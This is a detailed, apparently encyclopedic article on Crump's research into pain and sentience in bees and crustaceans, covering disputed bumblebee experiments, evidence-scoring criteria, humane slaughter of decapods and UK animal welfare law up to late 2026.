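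This is a clever way around the lack of verbal reports, but a mask might just weaken the signal. Performance would then drop first on the hardest tasks, and the result would look much like the one Birch predicts. Experimenters would have to match the tasks for difficulty to rule that out. *Insect Consciousness*, a paper on the same problem, adds that tests of this kind make sense only if very different brains can produce consciousness.

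Crump and Birch wrote two papers together on these questions. Crump is first author of *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* (2021). *Animal consciousness* (2022) is about how evidence from brains and evidence from behaviour fit together. LSE lists Birch as its first author, but the Royal Veterinary College lists Crump.

The two bee experiments described below look for two of the eight criteria from the government review, motivational trade-offs and self-protection. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) had already identified both gaps, noting that nobody had reported bees grooming an injury for long and suggesting research on how bees trade off harm against their other needs. Neither experiment tests the facilitation hypothesis, because neither compares conscious with unconscious perception.

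### Sweet feeders at 55°C

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace, Crump and two colleagues tested 41 foragers from eight colonies. Each bee entered an arena alone and found four feeders in a semicircle, two marked in pink and two in yellow. The feeders of one colour always held 40 per cent sucrose. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. At first all four were at room temperature, and the bee made five to ten trips from the nest. After a 45-minute break, the team heated the two feeders that always held 40 per cent to 55°C and let her forage again.

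When all four feeders held 40 per cent sucrose, heating one pair reduced the bees' feeding there from half of their total to 30 per cent. The weaker the sucrose in the cool pair, the more the bees fed at the heated pair.

Bees prefer stronger sugar at any temperature, so that pattern alone is not very informative. The important result is that the quality of the alternative affected the bees' choices more when the sweet feeders were hot. This suggests that the bees weighed the heat against what else was on offer, rather than avoiding it to a fixed degree. This statistical interaction was significant, though only just (p = 0.039), in an analysis of 32 bees. The team had excluded nine others that had not shown a clear preference for the sweeter feeders before the heating.

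Gibbons and colleagues' argument relied heavily on the bees' memory. A bee cannot tell how strong a sugar solution is until she tastes it. On their first trip, the bees landed on feeders without feeding 2.45 times on average, but on their last trip they did so only 1.09 times. They had apparently learned from the colours or positions which feeders were worth visiting. An animal that feels heat and tastes sugar at the same moment might just respond to the stronger signal, which would not require a complex brain. But a bee deciding where to land has to use her memory of both, and the team argued that this must happen in the central nervous system.

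The hermit crabs in the earlier trade-off experiments were being shocked as they decided whether to leave their shells, but their behaviour still shows why researchers value such tests. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) points out that the crabs first flinched at the same voltage in good and poor shells, while the voltage at which they left depended on the shell. This difference suggests that the crabs flinched by reflex but decided whether to leave.

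The team also ran a test in which the bees could rely only on memory. After training the bees with hot and cool feeders, the team offered them feeders of the same colours that were all cool and held only water. It reported that the bees chose as they had before, avoiding the colour that had been hot unless it had also been much sweeter. The team based this on finding no significant difference between choices with and without heat and sugar, but a test with only ten bees can miss quite a large difference. One comparison with the original experiment came fairly close to significance, at p = 0.07.

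### Could a bee do this without feeling pain?

Gibbons and colleagues called the result consistent with a capacity for pain, but not formal proof of it. Crump went further in his 2023 article for LSE, writing that it "suggests bees feel pain" because their responses were more than reflexes. However, a response that is more than a reflex does not necessarily involve feeling.

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025), two of ASENT's philosophers, accept that a trade-off like the bees' requires the brain to bring information together. But human brains do that all the time without any feeling, for instance when the cerebellum controls posture. Brown and Birch were unsure whether anyone had investigated if people make better trade-offs when they are conscious of the harm. It is also unknown whether species that make trade-offs tend to be good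 at trace conditioning or reversal learning. Trade-offs therefore lack the evidence that Birch's hypothesis requires.

The nematode worm that Irvine used against the grading rule is a problem here too. It will cross a barrier of harmful copper to reach the smell of food, more readily if the smell is strong, the copper is weak or it has not eaten for a few hours. Brembs, a neurogeneticist at the University of Regensburg, argues that once you know the worm's circuit, this "trade-off" comes down to a single inhibitory synapse. He gives a similar account of courting fruit flies, in which rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so the fly no longer registers danger properly and keeps courting. If neuroscientists keep finding mechanisms like these, they could explain away one behavioural criterion after another.

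Brown and Birch reply that these cases are a reason to be more precise about trade-offs, since much depends on what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how its nervous system makes it. They point to experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues in which thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank more as the drink got sweeter and as the tunnel got warmer, and the two effects combined smoothly enough for the experimenters to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of sweetness and temperature. Cabanac took this as a sign that rats convert comfort and taste into a common currency of feeling. Brown and Birch also say that trade-offs refute the old but still popular view of insects as reflex machines.

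That last claim is fair, and the use of memory makes the evidence from bees harder to dismiss than the evidence from the worm. Learning what a colour means and then weighing that against heat would take more than one synapse. But people also learn and use some things without being aware of them, so memory does not show that the bees feel harm as well as process it. The researchers are careful about this. In CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*, Birch said that the evidence is "not proof of pain", and Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, write that there can still be no formal certainty about insect consciousness. Other members of ASENT later adapted trade-off tests to language models.

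### An argument over 41 bees

Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University criticized the experiment itself in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* (2026). Nityananda is not opposed to the idea that insects matter, and Wild Animal Initiative's *A novel field method for assessing bumblebee welfare* (2026) describes his interest in studying their welfare.

Read and Nityananda modelled how an animal chooses when its information is noisy. In their model, an animal could appear to trade heat against sugar while giving each a fixed value, which even a microbe could do with hard-wired rules. They agreed that the bees had used memory, and that a significant interaction would be a sign of a more flexible trade-off. But when they re-analysed the data, they found no support for the original conclusion.

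The disagreement is mostly about how to handle differences between bees. The original model allows heat to affect each bee by a different amount. Read and Nityananda preferred a simpler model in which heat affects every bee equally. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, a reply published in 2026, showed that their own model fits the data far better, because the bees varied a great deal in how they responded to heat. The choice of model changes the answer:

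| | Model of Gibbons and colleagues | Model of Read and Nityananda |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bees | Predicted interaction (p = 0.033) | Significant interaction in the opposite direction |
| 32 bees without one influential bee | Predicted interaction (p = 0.041) | No significant interaction |
| All 41 bees | Predicted interaction (p = 0.037) | No significant interaction |

Gibbons and colleagues have the stronger argument. If bees clearly differ in how much they mind heat, a model that assumes they don't is hard to defend. The team's complaint that the critics attacked a model it never used is less convincing. The critics wrongly thought the original model also allowed for differences between colonies, but the p-value of 0.039 in the main text of the 2022 paper came from an earlier version that did. Gibbons and colleagues admitted the mistake and corrected the figure to 0.033.

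The two sides also disagree about what share of the bees was excluded. Read and Nityananda wrote that the team had removed nearly a third, and Gibbons and colleagues answered that nine out of 41 is about 22 per cent. Both figures can be defended, depending on whether the total includes the ten bees that had equal sugar in every feeder. None of those ten were excluded, and nine of the remaining 31 is 29 per cent.

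The original result has survived, but it is weak. All the p-values in its favour lie between 0.033 and 0.041, and the effect reverses under a different model. Read and Nityananda were not persuaded. Their January 2026 reply, *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*, used no new data. A new experiment with more bees would be more useful than a fourth paper about the same 41 bees.

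Crump was again third author on the 2026 reply. According to its contribution statement, he helped plan it, analyse the data and write the first draft.

### Grooming a burnt antenna

Some entomologists have argued, based on anecdotes, that insects feel no pain because they ignore their injuries and go on walking, feeding and mating. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in an experiment with 82 bees, reported in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They held a soldering iron at 65°C against one antenna of 30 bees for five seconds, a treatment chosen because brief contact at that temperature does no lasting harm. Another 28 bees were touched the same way with an unheated iron, and 24 were not touched. Four people who did not know which treatment each bee had received then timed its grooming on 25-minute videos.

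Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna for 18.1 seconds on average and the other one for 2.2 seconds, but it made no difference whether the iron had been hot. The effect of heat showed up only in the first two minutes:

| | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Hot iron (30 bees) | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated iron (28 bees) | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

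The team examined nine time windows, and only this one showed a significant effect after they corrected for multiple tests. Studies of crabs and prawns have also found that grooming is concentrated in the first few minutes, so the timing is plausible. Still, the effect is short-lived and its size is uncertain. In a separate comparison with the untouched bees, the paper gives the average for the burnt antenna as 2.85 seconds, without explaining why this differs from the 6.65 in the table.

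A sceptic could say that this grooming is a reflex too. In very old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords moved their legs towards a spot the experimenter had irritated, although no signal from it could reach the brain. Gibbons and colleagues answered that those movements were only roughly aimed and that nobody had measured them properly. They added that nerves from a bee's antenna run straight into its brain, so the grooming cannot be a spinal reflex.

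The reply deals with the spinal cord but does not rule out a simpler explanation. Insects groom to remove dust, pollen and mites, so the bees may have been cleaning an antenna that was sending unusual signals. The unheated iron controls for touch, but not for the stronger stimulus that a hot iron produces. A harmless sticky or strong-smelling substance would have been a useful extra control.

Crump's part in this study was smaller. He was sixth of nine authors and, according to the contribution statement, worked on the method and statistics and edited the text. Gibbons conceived the study with colleagues, helped run it and wrote the first draft.

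### Scoring the insects

Gibbons, Crump and four colleagues, including Birch and Chittka, also applied the eight criteria to insects in a 2022 review, *Can insects feel pain?* In his article for LSE, Crump reported that flies and cockroaches meet six criteria and beetles only two. Hymenoptera, the order that includes bees, wasps and ants, met four before the grooming study, and Gibbons and colleagues argued that their experiment added a fifth.

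| Insects | Criteria met | Evidence under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 6 | Strong |
| Cockroaches | 6 | Strong |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 5 (4 before the grooming study) | Strong (previously substantial) |
| Beetles | 2 | Some |

Flies and cockroaches therefore score higher than true crabs, which meet five criteria. As with the decapods, Crump and his colleagues found no insect that clearly failed a criterion, and he attributed the beetles' low score to a lack of studies. Nobody has studied sentience in most of the million or so insect species.

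He is right about the beetles, but the same point is also a reason for caution about the high scores. If no animal ever clearly fails a criterion, its score mostly goes up as scientists study it more, and the ranking partly reflects which insects laboratories study most. Bees, for example, went from "substantial" to "strong" because of one experiment, and two of their five passes come from studies by the same research group. If Read and Nityananda were right about the trade-offs, bees would be back to four passes.

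The grade also covers many untested species, because Gibbons and colleagues tested only one bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, and awarded the new criterion to the whole order. Crump defends this with the same comparison to laboratory rats that the government review used. Generalising is reasonable for other bumblebees, and probably for honeybees. It is harder to justify for ants and parasitic wasps, which live very differently and may benefit less from grooming an injured antenna or remembering which flowers were worth visiting.

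## Lecturer at the Royal Veterinary College and adviser on invertebrate welfare

In February 2023, Crump became a part-time Lecturer in Animal Cognition and Welfare at the Royal Veterinary College, and his LSE post also became part-time. The biography under his July 2023 LSE article listed both jobs. By April 2024, the Royal Entomological Society's *IAFF24 Final Programme* (2024) listed only the college, and the college's current profile of him lists the LSE job as a previous one. He therefore probably left LSE between those dates, although conference speakers often give just one affiliation. He still had the same title at the college in November 2026.

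He teaches mainly on the animal behaviour, welfare and ethics pathway of the college's biological sciences degree, and gives guest lectures at Queen's. According to the Royal Veterinary College, he also sits on its ethical review body for animal research, helps coordinate the Animal Welfare Research Network and is an associate editor of the journal *Heliyon*. He was formerly the college's local lead for the UK Reproducibility Network. He has chaired workshops on invertebrate sentience with Defra and charities, and discussed welfare law with government advisers from South Korea and New Zealand. He has also worked as a paid consultant to industry, according to an older college profile.

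### Insects in laboratories and on farms

Crump focuses on invertebrates because, according to his college profile, people kill over a trillion insects and perhaps 500 billion crustaceans a year, yet welfare scientists study vertebrates almost exclusively. Researchers who use insects rarely have to consider their insects' welfare. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) suggests that entomologists start with the "3Rs" (replace, reduce and refine), which researchers already apply to vertebrates.

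Replacing means using alternatives to live insects where they would work. Students could swap part of their insect collections for photographs on iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings. The team advised against a blanket policy of replacing vertebrates with insects. Reducing means using only as many insects as an experiment needs to detect an effect. Refining includes better rearing conditions, humane killing, and anaesthetics or painkillers for invasive procedures.

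These are mild proposals, and the team deliberately looked for changes that would benefit research as well as insects. That leaves open what to do when the two conflict, as they do in any experiment that has to hurt an insect to find out whether it feels pain. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that the painkillers also affect how insects move and learn, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a drug has eased an insect's pain or just slowed it down. Using fewer insects can also backfire. The dispute over the heated feeders has lasted partly because the main analysis had only 32 bees. A study too small to answer its question harms animals for little benefit, so the "minimum necessary" will sometimes be more insects than researchers use now.

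Insect farms raise the same questions on a much larger scale. *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world on welfare* (Birch, 2024) describes the industry's plan to raise insects on human food waste and grind them up as feed for larger animals. Crump told Ambrook, a company blog, that once scientists have established whether insects feel pain, the next step is to ask what humane treatment would involve, especially at slaughter. At the April 2024 conference, his talk on insect sentience came just before one on grinding as a humane way to kill black soldier flies.

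Crump, Birch and six colleagues published *Farmed insects: Opportunities for welfare improvement in the UK* in 2024. This is probably the "major report on farmed insect welfare for the UK government" that the Royal Veterinary College says Crump wrote, because it is the only report on farmed insects in the college's list of his publications. But the publisher was the Insect Institute, a non-governmental organisation, and the list does not mention a government commission. The report may therefore have been unsolicited advice to the government, unlike the 2021 review. Insect farming may get voluntary rules before it gets laws. The Royal Entomological Society and the UK Edible Insects Association are developing codes of practice for three farmed species, according to the society's *Welfare & Ethics*.

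Crump co-wrote two other sets of guidelines published in 2024. He wrote one with Ssuna and Siegmund, on animal welfare for international development organisations working in the Global South. He was first author of the other, *Guidelines for protecting and promoting decapod crustacean welfare in research* (Crump, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), with ten colleagues, including his former supervisor Arnott and Robert Elwood, who ran many of the experiments on pain in crabs. UK law does not regulate research on decapods, so scientists who want to treat them well have to rely on voluntary guidance like this.

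### Killing crabs, lobsters and octopuses

In 2025, Browning, Burn, Schnell, Crump and Birch updated the part of their government review on commercial practices. UFAW, the charity behind the journal that published the update, lists the main recommendations in a press release, *New paper identifies welfare improvements and research priorities for cephalopods and decapods*. The team repeated its 2021 calls to ban declawing crabs and selling live decapods to untrained people. The sales ban would stop online shops from sending live decapods to private homes. The team also wanted to ban "nicking", which is cutting a tendon in each of a crab's claws so that it can't pinch.

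Much of their advice is about killing. Crabs have two main nerve centres and lobsters have 13, so destroying the brain alone may not kill the animal quickly.

| Method | Evidence | The team's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling alive | Intense nerve activity in lobsters lasted up to 30–150 seconds | Likely to cause prolonged suffering |
| Chilling in ice | Lobsters and crayfish still had nerve activity after an hour | Not a humane way to stun if it only paralyses |
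| Electric stunning | The only one of four methods to work on edible crabs within a second | Use before killing |
| Spiking crabs | Most UK processors pierce only one nerve centre | Stun first, then pierce both |
| Splitting lobsters | Chefs typically split only the head | Stun first, then split from head to tail |

Electric stunning is the best of these options, but nobody has confirmed that it makes the animals unconscious. Stunned crayfish still showed a weak nerve response when researchers dropped them into boiling water. For octopuses, the only recommended method is an overdose of anaesthetic, which is unsuitable for animals that people will eat. The team therefore recommended banning octopus farms before they open in countries such as Spain, where a company has proposed one in the Canary Islands.

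Nicking is a harder case than the call for a ban suggests. Crabs that can still use their claws injure each other and the people who handle them, and the British industry considers elastic bands unsuitable for brown crabs because of the shape of their claws. Some Norwegian firms do use bands, so an alternative may exist, but the team listed developing an alternative as a research priority. A ban would be easier to defend if someone showed that bands work.

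Farmers raised an estimated 255 to 605 billion decapods in 2017, about 85 per cent of them shrimps and prawns. Some shrimp farms cut off a female's eyestalk to make her produce eggs, a practice the team wanted to ban. Most farmed shrimps are penaeids, a group for which the 2021 review found hardly any evidence of sentience, so the case for protecting them depends heavily on precaution. But in recent experiments, females that kept their eyestalks bred better and had hardier offspring, so a ban might benefit farmers even if shrimps are not sentient.

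### Does welfare depend on sentience?

Crump thinks that an animal has to be sentient for people to care about its welfare. In his LSE article, he asked readers to imagine leaving a pebble and a poodle in a hot car. The heat might damage both, but only the poodle would suffer, and he thinks that is why people worry only about the poodle.

His best-known opponent on this is Marian Stamp Dawkins, a professor of animal behaviour at Oxford, who thinks it is a mistake to define welfare in terms of consciousness. Birch explains in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?* that, for Dawkins, an animal's welfare is good if it is healthy and "has what it wants".

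The pebble does not settle the matter, because a pebble has no health or wants either. Dawkins's definition is also practical, since a scientist can measure how hard a cow will push a door to reach pasture without first working out what the cow feels. Crump's own 2020 paper on animal contests likewise used a definition of emotion that left out conscious feeling. But if a crab felt nothing, it is hard to see why anyone should care, for the crab's sake, whether it got what it wanted. Birch similarly argues that definitions that include consciousness better capture why welfare matters. Dawkins's definition may be enough for checking how a protected animal is doing, but it gives lawmakers little help in deciding which animals to protect.

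### Scientists as advisers

In a 2022 commentary, Crump argued that sentience researchers should inform policy and can do so "without sacrificing scientific integrity". Such researchers contributed to the UK Act of 2022 but not to the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966, and he thought the UK law defined sentient animals "much more plausibly". The US law at first covered only six species, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The Animal Welfare Act*. Congress extended it to warm-blooded animals in 1970, but the responsible agency interpreted this as excluding birds, rats and mice.

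The US law is a weak comparison because it is 56 years older and regulates particular uses of animals, such as research and exhibitions. Its list is certainly a poor guide to which animals are sentient, but it was never just a judgement about which animals can feel. The amendment that followed the 2021 review is a better example without the comparison.

Dawkins replied to the same article as Crump and took the opposite view, that sentience science and welfare politics should stay separate. She argued that separation makes clear that politicians can reasonably act on weaker evidence than scientists require, and helps scientists avoid giving too much weight to results that suit their politics. Birch (2022) answered in *Sentience and the science-policy interface* that science never provides certainty, that imperfect evidence still improves decisions, and that evidence should be of high quality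 in both science and politics.

Dawkins's second reason is more serious for Crump, who has graded the evidence on invertebrates, produced some of it and campaigned for laws based on it. The 2021 review's generous rating for painkillers in true crabs is the kind of error she would expect. But the reviewers also gave many low ratings and published their reasons, so readers can disagree with them. Read and Nityananda were likewise able to re-analyse the bee data. Separation also seems hard to put into practice, because a government deciding whether to protect crabs needs somebody to read the studies, and the people best able to do that have mostly worked on them.

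### Decapods and the law since 2022

In 2023 Crump wrote that there was "essentially no legal force" to stop someone from causing a crab or an octopus extreme pain. He and his colleagues had met MPs and held a workshop with the Home Office, and he hoped that the law would soon change. In January 2026, the committee that the 2022 Act created found that most of the gaps were still there. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* compares the main laws:

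| Law | Decapods | Cephalopods |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Included | Included |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Left out | Left out |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Left out | Included |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007 | Left out | Left out |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | Left out | Left out |
| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | Some provisions apply to invertebrates | Some provisions apply to invertebrates |

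The committee called for the first five laws to use the definition in the 2022 Act. The 2006 Act matters most because it makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering.

Crump's "no legal force" was a slight exaggeration, because the rules on killing forbid avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and that part of the rules covers invertebrates. It had little effect in practice, since there was no guidance on what counts as avoidable for a lobster. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the government committed itself in its Animal Welfare Strategy of December 2025 to publishing guidance on which methods of killing decapods comply with the existing rules, and to making clear that boiling them alive is unacceptable. This would explain the current law rather than introduce a new ban. Campaigners have since argued in a letter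 about Welsh law that boiling is already illegal, because humane alternatives exist and the suffering is therefore avoidable.

The government is moving slowly on regulating research on decapods. *Regulation of decapods*, a Home Office letter (Reynolds, 2026), set out a phased plan that begins with welfare standards led by industry, voluntary reporting and training. The government will consider bringing decapods under the 1986 Act only in a later phase. For now, a scientist in Britain needs no licence to repeat Crump's hermit crab experiments, or much more painful ones. In November 2026 Defra's advisers, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), still listed their review of decapod welfare among projects to start later.

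### Should the law protect insects?

After arguing at an internal Defra seminar that insects should be added to the 2022 Act, Crump wrote in 2023, "I think animal welfare law should protect insects." He argues that the law should be consistent, and that by the eight criteria the evidence for at least some insects is as good as that for the invertebrates the Act already covers.

Anyone who rejects the criteria will reject this argument too. Dawkins, in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, objected that people do many complex things without being aware of them, and that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. She was writing about crabs, but the objection applies equally to bees. Her point about machines is weaker, because an engineer who knows the criteria can build something to pass them, whereas insects evolved these abilities for their own uses. Her point about people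 is harder to answer, for the same reasons that Butlin's sceptic was hard to answer. It would not rule out a precautionary law, which requires only a realistic chance that insects suffer, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as proof. Barrett, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly*, wrote that there is "currently no scientific consensus on insect sentience", and Barrett has worked with Crump on insect welfare.

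Age is a more practical difficulty. The high scores for flies and cockroaches come from adults, whereas insect farmers often kill black soldier flies as larvae. The evidence for larvae is thinner, though it includes tobacco hornworm caterpillars tending an injured leg. The 2006 Act also excludes larval forms. Ministers can lift this exclusion for any invertebrates they add, but if they added insects without doing so, farmed larvae would stay unprotected. The 2022 Act has no age limit, so adding insects to it would cover larvae, but ministers would only have to respond when the committee reported on a policy that might harm insects.

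On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to two Defra ministers, Baroness Hayman of Ullock and Stephen Morgan. Veit (2026) reproduced the text in *Open Letter to the UK Government*. Crump is the first signatory, though he may not have organised the letter. The signatories asked the government to bring the other welfare laws, especially those of 1986 and 2006, into line with the 2022 Act. They also asked for a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of whether to add more animals to that Act. Ministers have the power to add animals, but currently have no standing procedure for deciding when to consider using it.

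The letter is more cautious than Crump was in 2023. It mentions farmed insects and quotes the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of sentience in insects, but does not ask ministers to protect insects. That makes it easier for people who doubt that insects feel pain to sign. A fixed process could also ease the worry about bias if the government appointed reviewers who had not already taken a public position on the question.
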